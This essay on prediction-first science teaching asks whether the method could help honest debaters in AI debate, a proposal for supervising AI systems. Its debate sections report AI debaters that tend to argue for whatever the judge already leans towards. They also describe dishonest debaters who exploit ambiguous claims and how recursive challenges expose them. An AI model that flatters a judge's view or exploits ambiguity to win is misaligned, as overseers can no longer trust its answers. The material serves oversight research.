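# Predicting Before Seeing: Prediction-First Teaching and Its Possible Use in AI Debate

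## What prediction-first teaching is, and what a judge does in an AI debate

Prediction-first teaching is a group of classroom methods in which students say what they expect to happen before they see what does happen. Science teachers use these methods most, often with a demonstration that is likely to surprise the class. AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. A science teacher and a truthful debater can both face an audience that is confident and wrong. Teachers have a procedure for this, but it is an open question whether a debater could use it, with the prediction, the result and the change of mind all inside one debate.

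*Conceptual change and wooly hats* (Glessmer, 2015) retells a simple example of the procedure from a 1990 article by Watson and Konicek. Children in a primary school class believed that sweaters, hats and down sleeping bags were hot, so they put thermometers inside them and expected the readings to rise. The readings stayed at room temperature. The children blamed cold draughts and spent days trying to improve the measurement. Eventually most of them accepted that some things, such as the sun or their own bodies, produce heat, while others only keep heat from escaping. They then tested whether a head would warm a hat by running around with thermometers in the hats they were wearing.

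### Predictions and misconceptions

A prediction-first sequence is any procedure in which a person states an expected outcome before seeing the actual one. Brod (2021), in *Predicting as a learning strategy*, applies the idea beyond science classes to any lesson in which students make a prediction before the teacher presents the correct answer. He argues that when the correct answer surprises students, they pay more attention to it.

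Commitment means recording the prediction or answer so that nobody can later misremember or deny it. Teachers usually do this on paper. In one lecture procedure that Arizona State University's *Interactive Lecture Demonstrations* describes, each student writes a prediction on a sheet with their name at the top, and the instructor collects the sheets but does not grade them. Joyce (2006), in the teachers' guide *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)*, gives other reasons for writing predictions down: students who have not predicted anything may not observe carefully, and a written prediction makes them want to know the answer.

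A prediction failure is a mismatch between the recorded prediction and the observed result. It does not by itself show what the person now believes. The children with the thermometers saw their prediction fail as soon as they read the scale, but they kept believing for days that hats were hot.

Their belief was a misconception, meaning a wrong belief that many people hold before instruction and that seems natural to them. The children had good reasons for it, since their parents had told them for nine winters to put on their warm clothes, and the clothes had felt warm. According to the National Academies' *Taking Science to School* (2007), such intuitive ideas can help later learning as well as obstruct it.

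Holding a misconception is different from not knowing, and test scores can show the difference. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics with five options per question, so a student who guesses at random should score about 20%. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, points out that students with thoroughly non-Newtonian ideas may score below that, because the test's writers drew the wrong options from interviews. He also quotes a 1985 study by Halloun and Hestenes at Arizona State University, which found that students' common-sense beliefs about motion had a large effect on how well they did in physics, and that conventional teaching changed those beliefs very little.

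### Three classroom methods and two ways of scoring them

In predict-observe-explain (POE), students predict the outcome of a demonstration and give their reasons, describe what they observe, and then reconcile their prediction with their observation. Kearney, in *Classroom Use of Multimedia-supported Predict–Observe–Explain Physics Tasks*, traces the method to Champagne, Klopfer and Anderson at the University of Pittsburgh in 1980. White and Gunstone promoted it under its present name in 1992.

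The interactive lecture demonstration (ILD) is an eight-step lecture procedure built on written predictions and measured results. Physics lecturers have used it since 1989. *Using Interactive Lecture Demonstrations to Create an Active Learning Environment* (Sokoloff and Thornton, 1997) describes the procedure.

In peer instruction, students vote individually on a conceptual question, discuss it with their neighbours and vote again. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur introduced it in 1991, and *Peer Instruction* (Crouch and Mazur, 2001) reports on its first ten years.

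Studies of these methods often report a normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved. With scores in per cent, the formula is:

normalized gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (100 − pre-test)

If a class averages 40% before a course and 70% after it, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its normalized gain is 0.5. A stronger class that goes from 80% to 90% gains only 10 points, but out of a possible 20, so its normalized gain is also 0.5. The measure is meant to make classes with different starting scores comparable, and it did so fairly well in Hake's survey of 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. Raw gains tended to be smaller where pre-test scores were higher (a correlation of −0.49), while normalized gains had almost no relation to pre-test scores (0.02).

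In the same survey, the 14 courses that relied on lectures averaged a normalized gain of 0.23, and the 48 that made substantial use of "interactive engagement" averaged 0.48. Interactive engagement covers any activity that gives students immediate feedback through discussion, whether or not they make a prediction, so the gap does not measure the effect of predicting. Hake also warned that collecting results by open invitation favours outstanding courses.

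The other common measure is the standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Hake's gap is 1.8 standard deviations of the interactive courses, but that standard deviation measures the spread between whole courses, so the figure is not comparable to an effect size based on individual students.

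### Debate as a way of supervising AI

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers. This stops working when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018) proposes a game to get around this problem. Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent only for winning.

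"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's last reply could have chosen wrongly without knowing it. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. By then the judge has followed a single line of argument instead of weighing everything about beaches and weather.

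Some debates end in a claim the judge can check directly. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to some enormous limit, and a smaller case works the same way. There are 25 primes up to 100. A dishonest debater who claims 26 must also say how many of them are no greater than 50. If she says 15, which is correct, she is claiming 11 primes in the upper half, where there are only 10, so her opponent challenges that half. They keep splitting the range until a single number remains, perhaps 91, which she has to call prime. It looks prime at a glance, but the judge can divide it by 7, get 13, and award her opponent the win without counting anything else.

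The formal result behind this assumes that the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debates of moderate length can then settle any question in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a single proposed answer can settle only questions in a smaller class, NP. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

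For human judges, the proposal rests on its claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent will expose any lie. According to the proposal, whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Researchers testing AI debate usually assign an honest debater to argue for the true answer and another debater to argue for a false one, then measure how often the judge picks the true answer. Many experiments add a comparison called consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Results have been mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human judges became more accurate after a debate but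 not after a consultancy.

### When the true answer sounds wrong

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might open with a false statement that the judge believes. The honest reply may then depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. People are also prone to belief bias, rating an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, whatever its logic. Irving and colleagues listed some possible remedies: take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, change the instructions, find out which kinds of question people judge badly, or train the judges. None of these involves showing the judge a result that contradicts the false belief.

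OpenAI's follow-up work had to deal with this kind of judge. In experiments in the second half of 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people stand in for the AI debaters and argue over questions from a book of physics puzzles. In one of their favourites, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the meltwater weighs what the ice weighed, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. But it is easy to picture the bubble as a hole that the water will fill, and the debater defending the correct answer has to argue against that picture in a few short messages. The puzzles confused judges so much that the early free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever,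 motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

An AI debater that can choose its own side may also avoid the unpopular answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models tended to choose the position the judge already leaned towards. Those debates were on subjective questions, so they show a tendency to favour the judge's view but do not show models abandoning a known truth. Most experiments prevent this by assigning the sides, but the honest debater must still persuade an unreceptive judge.

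### Three requirements

For the teacher's procedure to work inside a debate, three things have to happen:

1. The judge commits to a prediction.
2. The debate produces a verifiable result, meaning an outcome that the judge can confirm without trusting either debater.
3. The judge revises the disputed belief, and not only the prediction.

A teaching method or a debate experiment can meet one of these and miss the others, so it is worth checking them separately.

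Debate researchers have come close to asking judges to commit to a prediction. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion at several points, to see whether it settles as the debate goes on. Carro and colleagues had their judges choose between two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before the debate began. Both methods record a verdict on the question, which is not always a prediction. If a judge says that the water level will fall, anyone can watch to see whether it does. But some judges in the 2026 experiment had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research, and they could not check that by watching what happens. For a question like this, the honest debater would have to find a consequence of the judge's view that the judge could see confirmed or refuted.

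The prediction also needs precise wording. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous claims by later saying they had meant whatever suited them. A dishonest debater could reinterpret a failed prediction the same way, much as the children did with the draughts, unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what would count against it.

A classroom usually has a verifiable result, because the students can read the thermometer themselves, but an exchange of text usually does not. Irving and colleagues made such a result a condition of their scheme. Debaters may show the judge pieces of evidence too large to present whole, but the pieces must be genuine, since arguing about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The division of 91 by 7 meets the condition. The ice cube example nearly does, because a judge with a freezer and a glass could try it, although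 the ice might not melt within the ten minutes that the OpenAI team wanted judges to need.

That team wanted to test arguments based on understanding, so it avoided questions that a demonstration alone would settle. It decided this after trying a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed definitively what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Avoiding such questions was reasonable for the team's purpose, but it means we learn little from their work about how seeing a result affects a judge. The slinky question is also an example of how a judge can see an indisputable result and still not understand why it happens.

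Revising the belief is therefore a separate requirement, and probably the hardest. A judge can accept that the water level did not fall and treat the ice cube as an exception. Kearney describes a similar problem in a study by Tao and Gunstone, in which Year 10 pupils worked in pairs on predict-observe-explain tasks with a computer simulation of force and motion. Many changed their ideas during the tasks, but when the researchers questioned them later, many had gone back to the old ones.

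To find out whether a judge has revised the belief, one can ask about something the debate did not cover, as Carro and colleagues did in some of their experiments. A judge who began by thinking that supersonic aircraft had never existed would read the debate about policy in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Knowing only which statement about policy was correct would not help much with the question about the accident.

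The other difference between the classroom and the debate is time. The children with the thermometers had days to run out of excuses for a wrong prediction. In the 2026 experiment, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so an honest debater had at most 300 words to ask for the prediction, show the result and win the argument over what it meant.

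## Predict-observe-explain: falling objects and what students report seeing

Predict-observe-explain began as a way to find out what students believe. Its inventors in Pittsburgh originally called it DOE, for demonstration, observation and explanation. Kearney compares it to the usual pattern of research, in which a scientist states a hypothesis, gives reasons for it, gathers data and discusses the results.

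Gunstone and White (1981) took the procedure to Australia in *Understanding of gravity*. They wanted to know how well school-leavers in the state of Victoria understood gravity, and needed a method that would work with far more people than they could interview. They tested first-year physics students at Monash University in the first week of lectures in 1980, before university teaching could affect the answers. According to *A matter of gravity*, an earlier version of the paper, nearly all of the students had sat the state's school-leaving examination the year before. In each task, the students went through the three steps with a real physical situation in front of them.

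Gunstone and White concluded from the answers of 468 students that the students knew a lot of physics but did not relate it to the everyday world. The examination had evidently not exposed this gap. The title of White and Gunstone's 1992 book promoting the method, *Probing Understanding*, still describes a tool for diagnosis.

### The three steps with two falling coins

Dropping a heavy and a light object together is a convenient example, because many people expect the heavy one to land first. This belief appears at age five or six and lasts through primary school, according to *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review of research on how people expect objects to move. Air resistance barely slows a coin over a short drop, so a 10 cent piece and a 50 cent piece land almost together.

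NEMP, New Zealand's national programme for monitoring what pupils know, used these two coins in 1999. The task sheet began "THINK FIRST" and told pupils not to try anything yet. They had to circle the picture that showed how to hold the coins so that both would hit the floor at the same time. Among year 4 pupils, 76% chose the picture with the coins at the same level, but only 49% of year 8 pupils did. The older pupils carried out and interpreted the experiment just as well, so their wrong predictions probably came from an idea about weight that more of them held, rather than from carelessness.

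In a classroom version, the teacher holds up the two coins and asks whether the heavier one will land first, the lighter one will, or both will land together. Kearney gave pupils the same three choices before showing them a video of an astronaut dropping a hammer and a feather on the Moon. For a ball rolling off a table, he had them draw the path they expected, because a drawing shows more than a choice between options.

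Students also have to give a reason for their prediction, which requires them to decide which piece of knowledge applies to the situation. White and Gunstone stressed that a prediction is not a guess, as Vilhunen, Chiu and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Emotions and Observations Are Intertwined in Scientific Sensemaking* (2022).

A teacher who collects only predictions can overestimate how well students understand a topic. Kala, Yaman and Ayas (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Predict–Observe–Explain Technique in Probing Students’ Understanding about Acid–Base Chemistry*, asked 27 Turkish high school students to put tap water, lemon juice and hydrochloric acid in order of acidity, using the measures pH and pOH. Twenty-one got the order right, but only one of them gave a fully correct reason. Eighteen gave partly correct reasons and two gave wrong ones. One of those two reasoned that hydrochloric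 acid is more "searing" and can damage you if you touch it.

Students need to write down the reason for their prediction before they see the result, because people adjust their theories afterwards, often without noticing. Zimmerman, in a review of research on how scientific reasoning develops, describes experiments by Kuhn and colleagues in 1988 where participants looked at evidence linking foods to colds. One ninth-grader did not believe that choosing mustard or ketchup could make any difference, but as the evidence for a link mounted, he accepted it and built a theory about vitamins, ingredients and the temperature of the food. When the researchers asked participants what they had originally believed, many described a theory that fitted the evidence they had since seen. A written reason lets the student and the teacher check such memories.

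Next, the teacher drops the coins and the students write down what they saw. They then compare this with their prediction and explain any difference. The teacher asks how the original idea would have to change to fit the observation. A student who wrote that the heavier coin would land first because gravity pulls it harder is right about the pull, but has left out that the heavier coin is also harder to get moving, in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The teacher needs the student's reason as well as the prediction to identify this gap.

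Students do not always get that far. One of Kala and colleagues' students wrote that the prediction and the observation did not match, blamed this on answering without thinking, and resolved to study the topic a little more. This explanation leaves open whether the student had any wrong beliefs about acids.

### From finding out beliefs to changing them

Researchers who used the method to probe students' ideas noticed that students also learned from it. Kearney had two classes in Sydney work in pairs through 16 video tasks at the start of a unit on motion. He wanted to bring out their existing ideas and did not try to measure whether those ideas changed. But the pairs also debated and defended their views, especially while predicting, giving reasons and observing. By 2021 it was common to use the same steps to correct beliefs. *Seeing and Doing Are Not Believing* (Morphew, Kuo and colleagues,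 2021) describes one standard approach in physical science courses, in which students first make predictions that reveal their wrong expectations and then make observations meant as counterevidence.

This change of purpose makes accurate observation much more important. A teacher using the task as a probe can still learn about a student's thinking from a misreported result. But a lesson meant to change a belief doesn't work if a student who predicted that the heavier coin would land first sincerely reports seeing that happen, because the student has no failed prediction to explain.

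Falling objects make this kind of mistake easy. A coin dropped from two metres lands after about 0.64 seconds, moving at about 6 metres per second. If the teacher releases one coin a fiftieth of a second late, it is still about 12 centimetres up when the other lands. A student who expects the heavier coin to land first may see a real gap and attribute it to weight, while a student who expects a tie may attribute the same gap to an uneven release.

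In another post on her blog, Glessmer mentions studies in which students dropped or watched plastic and metal balls. Those who expected the plastic ball to fall faster were more likely than others to report seeing it do so, though presumably both groups saw the same balls. She compares this with a drawing that can look like either an old woman or a young one. People who had first seen an unambiguous old woman almost all saw an old woman in the ambiguous drawing, and people who had first seen a young woman saw a young one.

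### Children, falling objects and thermometers

Chinn and Malhotra tried to find out at what point children fail to learn from evidence against something they believe. Their 2002 paper reports four experiments with American fourth, fifth and sixth graders, roughly nine to twelve years old. Zimmerman's review describes the work in detail. The children did not design the tests or choose the hypotheses, so the researchers could focus on their reactions to the results.

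Some of the demonstrations were hard to see clearly. When someone drops a heavy and a light object together, it is difficult to watch both. When someone drops an object while walking, it falls so quickly that it is difficult to see where it lands. Other results were surprising but easy to read. Children expect the temperature to stay the same when baking soda is mixed with vinegar, or to rise because of the fizzing, but a thermometer shows a drop of about 4 degrees Celsius.

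Chinn and Malhotra divided the path from evidence to a lasting change of mind into four stages:

- **Observation:** the child may not see the two objects land together.
- **Interpretation:** the child may see it and still not connect it with the belief, or may dismiss the test as flawed.
- **Generalization:** the child may accept that these two objects fell at the same rate but not that others would.
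- **Retention:** the child may change the belief and later go back to the old one.

Chinn and Malhotra found that the main obstacle for children was observation. Children could change their beliefs in response to unexpected evidence, but only when they observed the result correctly. Teachers who rely on surprise might instead expect interpretation to be the hardest stage, with children seeing the result and arguing it away.

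One of the experiments compared three ways of preparing children for surprising results that were easy to read, such as the vinegar temperature. One group predicted the outcomes, another answered questions designed to make them reflect on the data without bias, and the third heard what scientists expected to happen and why. All the children then reported a prediction, an observation and an interpretation, and took a generalization test and, nine or ten days later, a retention test. The children who had heard the explanation did best on both tests, by 1.39 to 1.60 standard deviations, a very large effect that is about twice the advantage the fifth- and sixth-graders had over the fourth-graders (0.59 to 0.76).

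Chinn and Malhotra's further analysis suggests that the explanation helped by changing what the children predicted. A correct prediction made a correct observation more likely, and the correct observation led to correct interpretations and generalizations that lasted. The same pattern appeared when the researchers shortened the explanation.

These results fit poorly with prediction-first teaching, because the most successful children had learned what to expect and mostly predicted correctly. But every child in the experiment made a prediction, so it does not show that predicting is useless. It compares predicting from one's own ideas with predicting after an expert has explained the result. It suggests that a wrong prediction followed by a surprising result is often not enough for children of this age, and that an explanation beforehand can help them see the result at all.

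An honest debater could also explain the result before showing it, but the explanation would carry less authority. The children heard what scientists expected, and nobody in the room contradicted it, whereas a judge hears two debaters who each claim to know what will happen and why, and has no independent reason to trust either.

Adult judges may also get stuck at a different stage, when they interpret what they saw. Chinn and Brewer (1998) listed eight ways in which people respond to data that conflict with their beliefs, and found examples of all eight among undergraduates reading about dinosaurs. People can ignore the data, reject them, doubt them, call them irrelevant, set them aside for later, reinterpret them to fit the old theory, make a small change to the theory, or give it up. Only the last replaces the belief. Zimmerman notes that adults have more knowledge than children to draw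 on when finding fault with evidence. She also notes that people may hold beliefs about simple regularities, such as how fast things fall, without much conviction, which makes those beliefs easier to change. People would probably resist more when interpreting evidence against a political or religious belief, however clearly they saw it.

### What university students report after a demonstration

University physics students also misreport what they see. The 2011 conference poster *To What Extent Is Seeing Not Believing?* examined how students' beliefs before instruction affect what they take away from lecture demonstrations. Kelly Miller and Eric Mazur of Harvard, Kelvin Chu of the University of Vermont and Nathaniel Lasry of McGill University wrote the poster and published their main results in 2013.

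The researchers worked with introductory courses in mechanics and in electricity and magnetism at two large universities. They first measured what the students already knew, then asked them to predict the outcomes of demonstrations. The students reported what they had seen right after each demonstration and again several weeks later. The researchers compared these reports with the predictions and the actual outcomes.

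Roughly one in five observations did not match the actual outcome. Students who understood the concepts beforehand were more likely to observe and remember the demonstration correctly.

Students were also roughly 20% more likely to observe the outcome correctly if they had predicted it first, whether or not the prediction was right. For example, if this is a relative increase and 70 of every 100 students who made no prediction reported the result correctly, about 84 of every 100 who made one would do so. If students chose whether to predict, the prediction itself may not have caused the whole difference, since keen students might both predict more readily and watch more closely.

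Finally, students learned the concept only if they had observed the demonstration correctly, as Chinn and Malhotra had found in children. Students who already understood the physics were also better observers, so it would be hard to distinguish learning from prior knowledge if the team had not measured what students knew at the start.

We can't tell from a student's mistaken report whether the student saw the wrong thing or saw the right thing and recalled it wrongly a minute later. *Classroom demonstrations* (2023), an abstract from Mazur's group, reports that many students alter their memory of a demonstration to match their ideas about the physics. It recommends having students predict the outcome and discuss their predictions with each other beforehand, two activities that a 2004 comparison at Harvard had already tried to separate.

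### How a wrong prediction can still help

Predicting improves observation even when the prediction is wrong, although wrong ideas distort what people see. This is probably because students bring their wrong ideas, such as the belief that heavy things fall faster, to the demonstration whether or not anyone asks for a prediction. Making a prediction helps them know what to look for. A student who has written "the heavy coin will land first" will watch the floor at the moment of landing, while a student who has written nothing may be watching the teacher's hands.

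Both effects can hold at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without predicting, 75 of every 100 students who understand the physics report the result correctly, compared with 60 of every 100 who hold the misconception. If predicting raises both figures by a fifth, they become 90 and 72. Predicting helps the students with the misconception, but they still do worse than the students who understand the physics, and 28 of every 100 still report something that did not happen.

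An older experiment fits this account. In 1980 Kuhn and Ho paired children who were trying to work out which colourless liquids would change colour when mixed. One child in each pair chose the mixtures, and the other only saw the results. Both made progress, but the children who chose the mixtures progressed further and faster. Kuhn and Ho suggested that designing a test gives a child expectations to compare with the result. Zimmerman connects this to Chinn and Malhotra's finding that children observed better when they knew what to expect. Surprise may also help students remember a result, but that is a separate effect, which laboratory experiments can measure better.

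Predicting does less to correct a strong expectation when the result is hard to see. In *Top down and bottom up influences on observation*, Brewer and Loschky (2005) discuss the common assumption that a scientist's theory inevitably spoils observation. They cite Brewer and Lambert, who noted that scientists limit the damage with procedures such as laboratory notebooks, control samples and double-blind tests, in which neither participants nor experimenters know who is getting which treatment. Teachers can use simpler safeguards, such as filming the coins and playing the film slowly, using a thermometer instead of a hand on the beaker, or asking students to write down the result before anyone explains it.

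The same applies to a debate. A judge who watches a video of two falling objects could misreport which landed first because of what they expected to see, and then count the demonstration as evidence for the dishonest debater. Expectations are unlikely to change the answer when a judge divides 91 by 7 and gets 13.

Students can still observe a demonstration incorrectly when it is filmed and they have made several rounds of predictions. Vilhunen and colleagues tested this with paper muffin cups, which are so light that air resistance slows them noticeably. They showed about 110 Finnish students, aged around 16, three videos of two piles of cups falling side by side. The heavier pile always had twice the mass of the lighter one, with one and two cups in the first video, two and four in the second, and 16 and 32 in the third. Air resistance matters less as the piles get heavier, so the gap between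 their landings shrank. In the last video, the piles seemed to land together except in slow motion.

The students predicted, observed and explained each drop on a computer, and the activity took about 15 minutes. The first video was meant to confirm their belief that heavier things fall faster, and only the later ones challenged it. Of the 109 students whose answers the researchers could analyse, 20 (18.3%) never reported that the gap was shrinking. Most of these students saw the heavier pile land first every time and thought that the gap stayed the same. Without observing that the gap was shrinking, they could not reach the intended explanation.

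The experiment had no comparison group that watched the videos without predicting, so we can't tell whether predicting helped the other 89 students. But the results show that a student can go through all three steps three times in a row and still miss the result the lesson depends on.

*Seeing the real world* (2017) compares laboratory classes, in which students verify physics they have already met, with lecture demonstrations, some traditional and some with added steps for the students. Some of these activities looked alike, but students learned measurably different amounts from them. The paper suggests that this may be due to the role of prediction, the mental effort the activity demanded, or how engaged the students were. Because all three can vary together between a laboratory class and a lecture, a difference in test scores cannot be attributed to prediction alone.

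## Interactive lecture demonstrations and a test of the prediction step

Students who watch coins or muffin cups fall have to judge the result by eye. In an interactive lecture demonstration, a sensor usually takes the measurement and a computer graphs it for the whole lecture hall. David Sokoloff of the University of Oregon and Ronald Thornton of Tufts University settled on the procedure in 1991, after several years of research. They meant it for large lectures and for departments with too few computers for every student to do experiments.

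Sokoloff and Thornton (2017), in *Active Learning with Interactive Lecture Demonstrations*, gave a workshop of new physics lecturers these eight steps:

1. The lecturer describes the demonstration and performs it without displaying the measurements.
2. Each student writes a prediction on a prediction sheet.
3. Students discuss their predictions in small groups.
4. The lecturer asks the class for its most common predictions.
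5. Each student records a final prediction on the sheet, which the lecturer will collect.
6. The lecturer performs the demonstration again and displays the measurements.
7. A few students describe the results and discuss them with the class. Students may also fill out a results sheet.
8. Where it helps, the class discusses a situation that looks different but involves the same physics.

### The steps with a fan cart

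In one demonstration, described in a handout by Sokoloff and Thornton, the lecturer pushes a cart with a fan on it towards a motion detector and lets go. The fan pushes the other way, so the cart slows down, stops for an instant, reverses and speeds up. The prediction covers the time from just after the cart leaves the lecturer's hand until just before someone stops it. The lecturer asks students to pay particular attention to the point where the cart turns around.

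If students have to sketch the cart's acceleration over time, many will draw a line that touches zero at the turning point. Thornton and Sokoloff asked students a similar question about a toy car that rolls up a ramp and back down, and one student explained that at the top "it is no longer moving so the force is zero". But with no force on it, the car would stay at the top, and the fan cart would likewise stay at its turning point. If the cart leaves the hand at 0.6 metres per second and the fan changes its velocity by 0.3 metres per second every second, it stops after two seconds, and after four it is moving away from the detector at 0.6 metres per second. Its velocity changes at the same rate throughout, including at the instant when it stops, so the acceleration graph is flat.

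Performing the demonstration without the graph shows students which event they have to predict without giving away the answer. A student commits to a prediction by drawing the dip to zero on the prediction sheet, then has to defend it to neighbours and may change it before recording a final version. Each student gets one of the course's 100 points for taking part.

Students observe the result as a flat line on the screen, which is much harder to misread than two coins landing. They have to revise their ideas in the discussion afterwards, where the class might consider a coin tossed in the air, which also stops for an instant at the top while gravity keeps pulling it down. Sokoloff and Thornton warn lecturers not to start lecturing once the graph is up, because the discussion has to come from the students. They also recommend simple, single-concept experiments and apparatus that students trust.

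A lecturer can often know beforehand what the class will get wrong. In an interactive video about colliding carts by Teese, Laws and colleagues, more than 90% of the people interviewed believed that faster, heavier objects exert more force in a collision. By Newton's third law, the two objects push on each other equally hard, which force sensors on the carts can show. An honest debater would have to find out what a judge wrongly believes during the debate, unless the belief were as common as this one.

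### The published gains

Sokoloff and Thornton tested their students with the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE), a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics. They drew the options from students' written answers and from interviews (Thornton and Sokoloff, 1998, *Assessing student learning of Newton's laws*). Some questions have as many as nine options, so a student who guesses on those will rarely be right.

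Their baseline was 240 students who took Oregon's algebra-based physics course without its laboratory in 1989 and 1990. Fewer than 20% gave answers consistent with Newton's laws, both before and after the usual lectures, homework and exams. The average rise was about 7 percentage points.

In autumn 1991, lecturers on the same course replaced about two lectures with ILDs. The course usually had 400 to 500 students in two or three lecture groups. Students had a lecture's worth of ILDs on describing motion and, later, 40 minutes on Newton's first and second laws. Nearly 70% of the students not taking the laboratory then gave Newtonian answers. At Tufts in 1994, in a course of 160 to 200 students in a single lecture group, almost 90% did so after two 40-minute sequences.

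These are very large improvements, but Thornton and Sokoloff compared both courses with the Oregon students of 1989 and 1990, not with a class taught in the same term. The comparison is more reasonable because all the groups had very similar scores at the start. The Tufts students had also done two of the developers' new laboratories on motion before they saw any ILDs. Their scores rose by more than 75 percentage points over the course, and the ILDs accounted for almost 50, so roughly a third of the improvement came earlier. Tufts students first took the test on the first day of class, but after the ILDs the same questions were worth 45 of the 100 points on an exam, so they probably tried harder.

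The improvement lasted. On Oregon's final exam, about six weeks after the ILDs and with no more teaching on the topic, students did 6% better on the questions about force graphs. At Tufts, seven weeks after the ILDs, they did 7% better on those questions and 36% better on the ones about a cart on a ramp. Thornton and Sokoloff think the students needed time to assimilate the ideas. Revising for the final may also have helped. Unlike many of Tao and Gunstone's pupils, these students did not go back to their old ideas.

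The final exams also included ten new questions in unfamiliar settings. Thornton and Sokoloff used them to check students who had answered at least seven of the eight force-graph questions correctly. On nine of the ten new questions, at least 80% of these students at Oregon and 86% at Tufts gave the Newtonian answer.

Other universities got smaller gains. Lecturers in Sydney used ILDs in two projects over ten years, first with students who had completed senior high school physics and then with students who had not taken it. The first project went well enough that withholding ILDs from anyone in the second seemed unethical, so the second had no comparison class. *Implementing Elements of The Physics Suite at a Large Metropolitan Research University* (2011) describes a course that combined ILDs with new laboratories.

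| Course | Reported gain without ILDs | Reported gain with ILDs |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, the developers' own course | 8% | 74% |
| Sydney, 1999–2001, students with senior high school physics | 13–16% | 31–50% |
| Sydney, 2007–2009, students without it | no comparison class | 28–42% |
| Large US university, first physics course | 19% | over 50%, with new laboratories |

Sokoloff and Thornton put the gains at 40 to 70% when other lecturers use the method, and the Sydney results are mostly below that range. The Sydney students still gained at least about twice as much with ILDs as without. Oregon's baseline was also unusually low. *P^3* (2016) reports that students in traditional lecture classes at Michigan State University achieve normalized gains of 10 to 35% on the same test.

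Many other ways of making a course interactive produce gains of this size. Michigan State's redesigned mechanics course, the subject of *P^3*, had an average gain of 60%, and gains in various interactive courses at the University of Colorado Boulder ranged from 32 to 64%. The Sydney gains therefore look ordinary for an interactive course and do not show that predicting had a special effect.

### Four ways to present the same demonstration

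ILDs change several things about a lecture at once. Students talk to each other about physics, read computer graphs, follow a planned sequence of experiments and spend more class time on concepts. To find out what predicting contributes, researchers have to keep the rest the same. Catherine Crouch, Adam Fagen, Paul Callan and Eric Mazur came close to this in a Harvard study, published in 2004 as *Classroom demonstrations*.

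The study took place in an introductory physics course for 133 premedical students, who met every week in sections of 15 to 20. The sections saw seven demonstrations over the semester. In one, a rubber ball and a putty ball each hit a bowling pin, and the question was which would knock it over. In another, two balls raced along tracks that started and ended at the same heights, but one track dipped lower in the middle.

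Each week, a section met the demonstration in one of four conditions:

- No demonstration: the section did not see it.
- Observe: students watched it and heard the instructor's explanation.
- Predict: students first spent a few minutes choosing an outcome from a list, without discussion, and recorded their choice on an electronic voting system. They then watched and heard the explanation.
- Discuss: students wrote their own prediction on a worksheet, watched, wrote down what they saw, compared the two and discussed them with two or three others before hearing the explanation.

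The conditions rotated so that every student was in each one roughly equally often. Students who missed a week went into the no-demonstration group for that week. This could have put more weak students in that group, but the group's average final grade was 70.2%, compared with 71.6% in the other three conditions.

At the end of the semester, the students took a test in which they had to predict and explain the outcomes of the same seven situations. Graders accepted only complete and correct explanations. Crouch and colleagues analysed 854 answers from 122 students.

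| Condition | Answers | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 297 | 61% | 22% | 0 min |
| Observe | 220 | 70% | 24% | 11 min |
| Predict | 179 | 77% | 30% | 13 min |
| Discuss | 158 | 82% | 32% | 21 min |

Crouch and colleagues concluded that students learn little, if anything, from traditional demonstrations, and that a couple of minutes of predicting improves their understanding. The first conclusion is about explanations, on which students who watched a demonstration scored 2 points higher than students who saw none. The students who watched scored 9 points higher on outcomes, a statistically significant difference.

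### Predicting compared with only watching

The second conclusion is the one that matters most for prediction-first teaching, and it depends on comparing students who predicted with students who only watched. Crouch and colleagues published significance tests only against the no-demonstration group. The table has enough information to make the missing comparison, with the standard test for a difference between two proportions:

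z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the share correct in the two groups combined. The denominator estimates how far apart the two shares would typically be by chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if z is above 1.96.

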